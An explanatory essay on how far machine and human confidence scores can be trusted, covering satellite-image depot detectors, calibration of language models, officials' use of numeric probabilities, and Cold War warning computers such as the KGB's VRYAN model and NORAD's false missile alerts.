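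In the search, the network scored 19.7 million overlapping pieces of imagery, and only about one in 9,500 scored above 0.9. After the researchers merged neighboring detections, 354 candidate sites remained. These included all 16 real sites, but the other 338 were false. Fewer than 5% of the candidates were correct, even though each was based on scores above 0.9.

The network was still very useful, because a person can check 354 places far faster than they can search 90,000 square kilometers. But its scores should not be read as the chance that a given candidate was real. That chance would probably be even lower for chemical depots, because an air defense site has a distinctive layout of launch pads, while a depot may look like any other group of warehouses.

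### When a second model agrees

Suppose a second depot detector, calibrated on the same kind of test, also gives the site a score of 0.92. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, its image evidence multiplies the odds by 11.5 again. This raises the odds from 0.116 to about 1.34, and the probability from 10% to about 57%.

If the second detector repeats the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at about 10%. Two models from different companies could come close to this if they were trained on the same pictures of depots with the same kind of fence. An analyst cannot tell from two scores of 0.92 whether the second adds anything. The outside contractors in the Iraq case posed the same problem, because they had based their view of the tubes partly on an analysis the CIA already had.

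An agency could test whether the two detectors' errors are independent by checking how the second detector scores the original's false alarms. If the errors are independent, the second detector should give a score of 0.92 to only about 2% of them. If it gives that score to 80% of them, and to 90% of the real depots that the original detector scored at 0.92, its agreement multiplies the odds that a site is a depot by only 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). This raises the probability from 10% to about 11%.

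Additional models help most when they examine something different. Cannaday and colleagues trained further networks to find launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and combined their results at each candidate site. The best combination that kept all 16 real sites reduced the number of false candidates from 338 to 39. This multiplied the odds that a candidate was real by almost nine, though the probability was only 29%. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations and judged them all on the same 16 sites.

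### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

The correction for prevalence assumes that depots and other sites look the same in the new country as they did in the test, but they may not in different terrain or weather. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 image models identified the type of land or scene in satellite and aerial pictures, both clear and with artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur added. On clear images the models were right 84% of the time on average and well calibrated, with a typical ECE of 0.03 to 0.04, so newer models do not always show the overconfidence that Guo's team found.

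Cloud made the models inaccurate and overconfident. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell to 34%, and 15 of the 16 models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.2. At the highest level, accuracy was 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Models trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this training made the models insensitive to changes in the image, so their confidence scores stayed high as their accuracy fell.

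Neither temperature scaling nor averaging five versions of each classifier solved the problem. Temperature scaling failed because the researchers had chosen the temperature using clear images, as an agency might. Sending the lowest-scoring images to a person, a common safeguard, also failed because many wrong answers had high scores.

A person would notice that a photograph was completely covered in cloud, so the worst results exaggerate the practical danger. Partial cloud and mild blur are more likely to go unnoticed. The experiment also changed only the quality of the images and kept the same places, so it did not directly test unfamiliar terrain. A new region changes more about an image than blur does, and there is little published evidence on how reliable confidence scores are there. Lehmann's team reviewed 152 papers on satellite-image models, and none reported calibration.

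Deception changes what a given score means. In the earlier count, 23 depots and 198 other sites scored 0.92, so about 10% of the sites with that score were depots. If the government disguised 20 of those depots so that they no longer scored 0.92, only 3 of the remaining 201 sites would be depots, or about 1.5%. Testing would not reveal the change, because the test data don't include the best-hidden depots.

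### Language models and three kinds of confidence

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses softmax to give every possible next token a probability. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) distinguishes three ways to get a confidence figure from such a model.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model computes for each possible next token. If an analyst asks whether the four buildings are (A) a depot or (B) a fertilizer store, a developer can read off the probability of "A". Free-text answers are harder to score, because a model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True".

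Stated confidence is the number or phrase, such as "80%" or "highly likely", that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose from ten phrases, including "unlikely", "highly likely" and "almost certain". These resemble the terms that intelligence analysts use, so an analyst could easily copy a phrase from a machine's draft into an assessment without checking whether the model's use of it was calibrated.

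Agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If eight of ten answers are "depot", the agreement is 80%. Low agreement can reveal a guess, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Like the second detector that only repeats the original one, ten answers from one model don't provide independent confirmation.

Results from 2026 show that all three can be badly calibrated. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared three measures of confidence for one eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same science questions. The ECE was 0.32 for the probability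 of "True", 0.38 for the average probability of the answer's tokens, and 0.58 for those token probabilities combined without averaging.

Calibration is also worse on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this using a model's most common answer over several attempts and the average confidence it had stated for that answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6% on familiar kinds of question and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to 9.7% and 18.2%, so the improved model was about as poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as the original had been on familiar ones.

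*Position* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. This is plausible, because rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to express doubt.

No kind of confidence is clearly the best. Earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking of stated confidence and token probabilities can change with the method of comparison, even for identical answers. Much of this work uses small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But the tests mostly use questions with short, known answers, so they provide little evidence about how reliable a model's confidence is when it judges that a closed country is hiding nerve agent.

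### Can people tell when a language model is likely to be wrong?

Most users see only a model's prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could judge from the prose alone how likely an answer was to be right. They recruited 301 members of the public and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

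In the basic experiments, 122 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They generally overestimated it. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' token probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which participants did not receive.

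Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Participants believed longer explanations more but were no better at spotting the wrong ones. They responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, participants' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

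Yet this did not help participants answer the questions themselves. Those who had to choose an answer picked the model's 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right only 33% of the time, because most knew little about the subjects. A warning that a model is unsure is more useful to an analyst who can order another photograph or call a chemist.

The size of the overestimate may not carry over to ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants could not know that the questions were unusually hard for the models. The effect of length is more worrying for intelligence work, because a language model can produce a long, detailed assessment from very little evidence.

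Explanations can help when readers can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Seeing an AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Also seeing an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In a separate test with verbal logic problems, people who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected more of its mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%).

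The difference may be that readers can follow a verbal argument step by step but can't easily check a verbal description of a visual pattern. If so, a model's explanation might help an all-source analyst find a gap in a draft's reasoning, but only reassure an imagery analyst about a doubtful identification of a building. Showing people the model's probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy in either kind of task.

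### Do people act on calibrated scores?

Better calibration of a confidence score may not change how people use it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed participants forecasts of rain and of whether borrowers would repay loans. Calibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but calibration alone did not bring participants' decisions closer to the predictions in either task. Participants' reported trust did not change either.

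Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also exaggerated the calibrated scores, for example by showing an 80% chance as 90%. They did this because people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. An intelligence agency should be reluctant to copy this, because a decision that follows the score more closely isn't necessarily better, and a later reader might mistake the exaggerated figure for the calibrated one.

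### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch colored dots for one second. An AI then said which color had the most dots and gave a confidence score. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. Each participant did 50 rounds with one of four kinds of score.

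| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The group with an overconfident AI eventually did as well as the group with standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned the pattern. A depot detector could produce something like reversed scores if a government built convincing decoys and disguised its real depots.

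The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw plenty of errors, and its scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people would probably find it harder to learn if they found out the correct answers late or never.

Weapons analysts usually get little feedback on whether a model's scores were right, especially for low-scoring sites, which hardly anyone inspects. An agency could supply feedback by training analysts on archived images of known sites. But if half of those images showed depots, analysts would learn that a score of 0.92 is right nine times in ten, when in a real search it might be right only once in ten.

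## Do numeric probabilities make officials more certain?

Even a perfectly calibrated model score could mislead an official who took it for a measurement. Intelligence officers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether to give policymakers numeric probabilities, but researchers began testing the competing claims on officials only about a decade ago. In those experiments, reading numbers instead of words did not make officials noticeably more certain, and sometimes made them more cautious. Having to produce numbers, however, pushed their answers closer to 0% or 100%. All the estimates came from people, so the results apply only indirectly to model scores.

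### The argument over false precision

Critics say that numeric probabilities make guesswork look like science. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, the author of a leading intelligence textbook, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend."

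The classic reply, from Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, is that vague words hide disagreement. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

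This kind of misunderstanding may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Numeric probabilities can expose disagreements. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* describes how President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Obama asked why they differed, which he might not have done if both had said "probably". Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers had had a run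 of recent successes, while his own experience with the Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

### The US likelihood scale

US agencies have settled on a compromise in which analysts use words that each stand for a range of probabilities. ODNI sets out the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which covers analytic standards.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
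|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of probability terms, and products that mix them must explain that they mean the same thing. The scale has no term for 0% or 100%. It may have limited influence in practice, since a contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that few assessments use it.

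Readers also interpret probability phrases in their own ways. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well different percentages fitted eight phrases. The best fit for "almost certainly" averaged 84%, barely above the 83% for "very likely" and well below 95%, where the US range begins. "Remote chance" averaged 23%, higher than "very unlikely" at 19%. When 27 British analysts did a similar task, their readings fell within the US ranges only 53% of the time, compared with 79% for ranges based on the Canadians' answers.

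These averages probably overstate the problem at the ends of the scale. Someone who misreads "remote chance" has little room to guess too low, so a few very high answers can pull the average up. The analysts also came from countries with their own scales. But giving readers the official definitions may not help much. In another part of the research, members of the public in Britain and Australia could consult the official table of meanings while reading sentences from climate reports. Their best estimates fell within the official ranges only about a quarter of the time.

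### How much precision can forecasters justify?

Lowenthal's question about 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 has an empirical answer, at least for forecasts. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting tournament, estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. Friedman, Baker and colleagues analyzed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

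The forecasters had all given percentages. The researchers rounded each percentage to the midpoint of a broader category and checked whether this made the forecasts less accurate. On the US scale, for example, 60% and 75% both become 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely". Rounding would not reduce accuracy if the finer detail were only noise.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0625 (0.25²). The table gives the average increase in the Brier score after rounding.

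| Forecasters | Seven categories of the US scale | Three equal categories | Two equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| "Superforecasters" (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. Even so, the best forecasters lost the most from vague language.

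On a typical question, rounding the group's forecasts to about six equal categories, each about 17 points wide, did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Lowenthal was therefore roughly right about ordinary forecasters. The average superforecaster could use about 11 categories, each about nine points wide, so the difference between 60% and 70% was meaningful in their forecasts. Among people of similar accuracy, training, practice and teamwork predicted who could make finer distinctions. Education and numeracy did not, despite Kent's division of his colleagues into "poets" and "mathematicians" according to their comfort with numbers.

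The US scale therefore loses little accuracy if readers take each word to mean the middle of its range, but the research by Ho and colleagues suggests that many do not. Cruder language, such as the "we judge" that the 2002 estimate used about Iraq's biological weapons program, loses far more. Readers can infer little from it except that the analysts think a statement is more likely true than false, so it amounts to a scale with two categories.

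The tournament questions were easier to score than most questions about secret weapons because each had a clear answer. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues expect people to find present facts easier to estimate than future events, but that may not be true when a government is hiding the facts.

### Officials who read numbers

Even justified precision could mislead readers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports a test of this, run in August 2015 on 407 national security officials attending two US military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies, and the rest were foreign officers.

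At the National War College, 208 officials read about three hypothetical decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly varied whether each official saw probabilities as words or percentages, and whether the odds in each case were favorable, neutral, or unfavorable. The officials then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials at Air University read only the neutral version of the hostage case, and 1,458 members of the public did the full experiment online.

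In the neutral hostage case, analysts gave a 65% chance ("likely") that ISIS was holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria. If the hostages were there, special forces had an 80% chance ("very likely") of rescuing them alive. There was a 50% chance ("even chance") that US soldiers would be hurt or killed, and a 35% chance ("unlikely") of harming civilians.

| Participants | Cases | Change in support for acting when percentages replaced words |
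|---|---|---|
| National War College | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| National War College | Neutral hostage case | −0.92 |
| Air University | Neutral hostage case | −0.81 |
| Online public | All | −0.45 |

At Air University, average support for acting fell from 5.33 when probabilities were given in words to 4.52 when they were given as percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Each change was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The shift toward waiting was weaker in the other groups.

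The evidence that numeric probabilities make officials more cautious is narrower than the study's summary suggests. At the National War College, only one of the nine combinations of topic and odds, the neutral hostage case, produced a significant change in support for acting. Officials at Air University read the same case, so the effect in that case is fairly secure. For other decisions, the clear evidence comes from members of the public.

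The study gives firmer grounds for rejecting the opposite fear, that percentages make officials more willing to act. Percentages did not consistently raise support for acting in any of the cases, even when the odds were favorable. Participants who had seen percentages reported slightly more confidence in their decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is unclear why percentages made people more cautious. They may have helped readers see how the risks combined. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52% (0.65 × 0.80). That is hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely".

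The words may also have implied better odds than the percentages did. The British analysts in Ho and colleagues' research took "likely" to mean about 74% and "very likely" about 83%, which would give the raid a 62% chance of success. They took "unlikely" to mean 28%, so the danger to civilians would have seemed lower too. If the officials understood the words in the same way, those who saw percentages were judging a worse plan, and they were cautious because of the odds, not because the odds were given as numbers.

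### What officials want to know besides the odds

A probability does not tell a reader how good the evidence is, and a precise figure could distract from that question. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials given a probability would still take other information into account. In August 2016 they presented 223 officials at the National War College with three hypothetical decisions, each including a percentage estimate. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were at a compound at either 60% or 75%. The text then described how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how far they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their estimate.

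Officials' support for acting depended on the percentage, how much the analysts disagreed and the prospect of learning more. The reliability of the evidence had an effect on that support that was just short of statistical significance, but it did affect other answers, including how hard officials thought the decision would be to defend in public. Even when analysts said that further work was unlikely to change their estimate, officials were more inclined to wait if the analysts disagreed (5.01 out of 7) than if they largely agreed (4.31).

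The percentage therefore did not lead readers to overlook the caveats. But the text was only two paragraphs long, and the caveats came right after the number. An adviser who sees a model score in a summary may find the caveats on another page, or not at all.

In 2007 the quality of the evidence helped decide how the United States responded to a suspected nuclear weapons program in Syria. Analysts had found a reactor at al-Kibar, but nobody had found the other parts of a weapons program, such as a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling President George W. Bush that the reactor was surely part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and there was time to learn more. Israel destroyed the reactor later that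 year.

Low confidence could have meant that analysts were relying more on what they knew about Syria than on evidence from the site, or that new evidence could easily have changed their minds. Hayden's pairing of near certainty with low confidence makes sense under the first meaning, although it was nonsensical by National Intelligence University's standard. A president cannot tell from a single confidence level which meaning the analysts intend.

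### Officials who have to produce numbers

Expressing probabilities as numbers had a less welcome effect on the people making the estimates. In the 2017 study's second experiment, the 208 National War College officials and 1,561 members of the public judged how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, including one that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages, while others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

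Officials who used percentages were more certain than those who used words. Their answers were an average of 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the word group. Their Brier scores, which measure accuracy, were 14% worse on average, and the extra certainty accounted for this gap. Among the public, people who used percentages scored 11% worse than those who used words.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers translated words into numbers. They divided the probability scale equally among the seven phrases, so "very likely" covered roughly 72% to 85%. An official who chose "very likely" but meant 90% would have seemed less certain than they were. When the researchers used other translations, the officials' gap shrank to between 6% and 8%.

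The problem was concentrated among the least accurate people. Without the worst-scoring quarter, the officials' gap fell from 14% to 5%, and it was not significant in the better-scoring half. Friedman and colleagues infer that training or more effort could largely remove the bias. That is plausible, but they used scores from this same test to identify the weak assessors. If using percentages made some people score badly, removing the worst scorers would shrink the gap even if numbers affected everyone equally.

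Officials are also overconfident when they use words. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials, probably including these 208, and had some of them answer with the same seven phrases. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Numbers may make overconfidence worse, but they also make it easier to detect, because people can score a percentage without first converting words into a number.

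### Two minutes of training

In the larger survey, this overconfidence made the officials' estimates less accurate, on average, than answering "50%" to every question, which would have given a Brier score of 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did have useful knowledge, but their excessive certainty more than canceled it out. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

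Friedman also tested a quick remedy. Before starting, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain every time. The text included a graph of the earlier results. These officials scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution.

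This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered "50%" to every question. They also took the survey immediately after reading the explanation, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week. The same advice would have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because their Middle East forecasts were already underconfident.

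The survey also found that the wording of a question affected the answer. Some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to no more than 100%, but they came to 110%, because people were too ready to believe whichever version they saw. An image model that labels four buildings "possible chemical weapons storage" gives the analyst only one possibility. Also asking for the chance that the buildings store fertilizer might reduce the bias.

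### From human estimates to model scores

Both the word and percentage versions of the 2017 scenarios included the analysts' warning that their judgments were subjective and their information incomplete. Model scores often lack such a warning. The experiment therefore tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigor even when readers have just seen that warning. The percentages were also round figures, such as 65% and 80%. A score of 0.87 on a satellite image looks more like an instrument reading, and readers may treat it as one.

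Logg and colleagues varied whether the same estimate seemed to come from an algorithm or from people, while Friedman's experiments varied whether probabilities were given in numbers or words. No published experiment seems to have varied both for judgments of this kind.

Such an experiment would be simple to design. Each official would read one of four versions of the same report, in which either an analyst or an image model judges that a site is "likely" to be a weapons depot or gives it a 65% chance of being one. If percentages made officials more cautious when they came from the analyst but not from the model, the reassuring results from 2017 would not apply to software. If attributing the judgment to a model completely canceled the effect seen at Air University, detecting that would take roughly 560 officials by the usual statistical standards, more than both of the 2017 groups combined.

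Applying the likelihood scale to a model score creates a further risk. An analyst who looked up 0.87 on the US scale would write "very likely". But in a country where only 1% of sites are depots, a site with that score could have about a 6% chance of being one, which is "very unlikely" on the same scale. Later readers would find the phrase harder to correct than the score, because they could not tell that the phrase came from a model.

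The contributor to The Cipher Brief recommends asking a language model for a probability and comparing it with the analysts' own. When the writer asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, the response was "Possible (30–50%)", on a scale that the writer had proposed. On the official scale, most of that range is "unlikely" and the rest is "roughly even chance". Comparing the model's estimate with their own could help analysts find gaps in their reasoning, provided they write theirs down before seeing the model's.

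## What happened when computers warned of nuclear attack?

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet warning computers gave false reports of missile attacks, and the people on duty rejected them within minutes. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power. The scores were harder to reject because no single observation could show that they were wrong.

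### The KGB's score for Soviet power

The fullest American account of the model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board reported that the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model's name, VRYAN, is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

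KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they tried to measure how close it was to that point. Their computer model combined 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

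The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. KGB experts thought a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from a first strike and 70 would give it a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score was 45, and if it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model. One sentence in the board's report says the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of falling below 40, but censors removed the words just before it, so the claim's source is unclear. The board found no evidence linking the model to war plans and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

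A score of this kind depends heavily on its weights. Suppose a much simpler model has two inputs, and the Soviet Union has 90% of American military power but 30% of American economic power. With equal weights, the score is 60, which the KGB's experts considered safe. If the economy counts three times as much as the military, the score is 45 (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30). Short of a war, probably nothing could show which weights are right.

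The score measured relative strength, but Soviet leaders needed to know whether the United States intended to attack. The KGB assumed that relative strength indicated intent, and the model could not test that assumption. The score may have been a fair summary of Soviet weakness, even though the United States was not preparing to attack. The board used American simulations that approximated VRYAN and estimated that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed.

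### Did Soviet leaders believe it?

The board suspected that a seemingly scientific model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is plausible, but the board gave no direct evidence for it. The evidence that some leaders feared an attack is stronger. In a speech that the National Security Archive published in 2018, KGB head Yuri Andropov made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike part of the agency's "main objective" from 1981.

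The historian Simon Miles doubts both that the fear ran so deep and that the computer caused it. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he points out that Andropov told East Germany's security chief in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". He also argues that the project, which he calls RYaN, was still in research and development in November 1983. That month NATO held Able Archer, an exercise rehearsing the use of nuclear weapons, which some writers believe nearly provoked a Soviet attack. Barely a month earlier, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project were still to come.

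The KGB and its allies did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The signs they considered included unusually full parking lots at government buildings in Washington, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, reported in a 1984 record, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, that the KGB had created a division to lead the project only that July. A visiting KGB general warned him that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without many of the expected signs.

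Many officials in the Soviet bloc distrusted the computer. Wolf later called the project a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, said in 1985 that American computers often mistook geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet systems deserved the same skepticism.

The two accounts may partly describe different things. The board described a model that scored the balance of power, while much of Miles's evidence concerns a system for detecting an imminent attack. The KGB could have been producing monthly scores while it was still arguing over the list of signs of an attack. But the board's sources for those scores remain secret, and historians have never had general access to the KGB's archives, so the model's influence is still unknown.

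In two estimates in 1984, American analysts wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board called these estimates overconfident because the agencies had little intelligence on what Soviet leaders thought. If Miles is right, the analysts were correct, but they still lacked the evidence to be so certain.

### False attacks on American screens

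The US warning system relied on satellites, which detected the heat of rocket motors soon after launch, and radars, which tracked the missiles some minutes later. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

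False indications were common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater examined them in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conference calls about sensor readings, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, listed five such conferences in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

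| Date | Cause of the warning | Had a sensor detected a real object? |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | Yes |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live system | No |
| March 15, 1980 | One of four Soviet missiles in a training launch seemed to be heading for the United States | Yes |
| June 3, 1980 | A faulty chip altered NORAD's messages | No |
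| June 6, 1980 | The same fault returned during testing | No |

On November 9, 1979, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to records that the National Security Archive published in 2020. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for testing NORAD's computers had "inexplicably" reached the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the fault. Early press reports had blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape.

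NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion. In a well-known story, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from waking President Carter when his military assistant, William Odom, called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Odom's notes from the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether that call happened.

On June 3, 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD told SAC it had detected none. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

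A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

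In the November alarm, only the first of these reasons would have been much help. The false data came from a simulation of an attack, so they presumably looked like one. They also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, but only because every screen was showing the same NORAD data, so the satellites and radars were the only independent check.

Starting the engines on June 3 was a commission error, but it was reversible. SAC's instructions required it on any indication of attack. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before acting, under most conditions. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other posts. It also built a separate site for testing software. In 1985 GAO put the cost of the fixes at more than $16 million.

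### How reassuring were the human checks?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data. But GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. A crisis matters because an alarm, like a depot detector's score, has to be weighed against the odds beforehand. If an alarm is 100 times as likely during an attack as without one, it raises a one-in-a-million chance of attack to about one in 10,000, but if a crisis had already made the chance 1%, it raises it to about 50%.

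A missile test could have weakened the other safeguard, which was checking the warning against the sensors. Only 11 weeks before the chip failed, sensors had detected real missiles in a Soviet test, one of which seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed during that test, officers could not have dismissed the numbers on their screens on the grounds that the sensors showed nothing.

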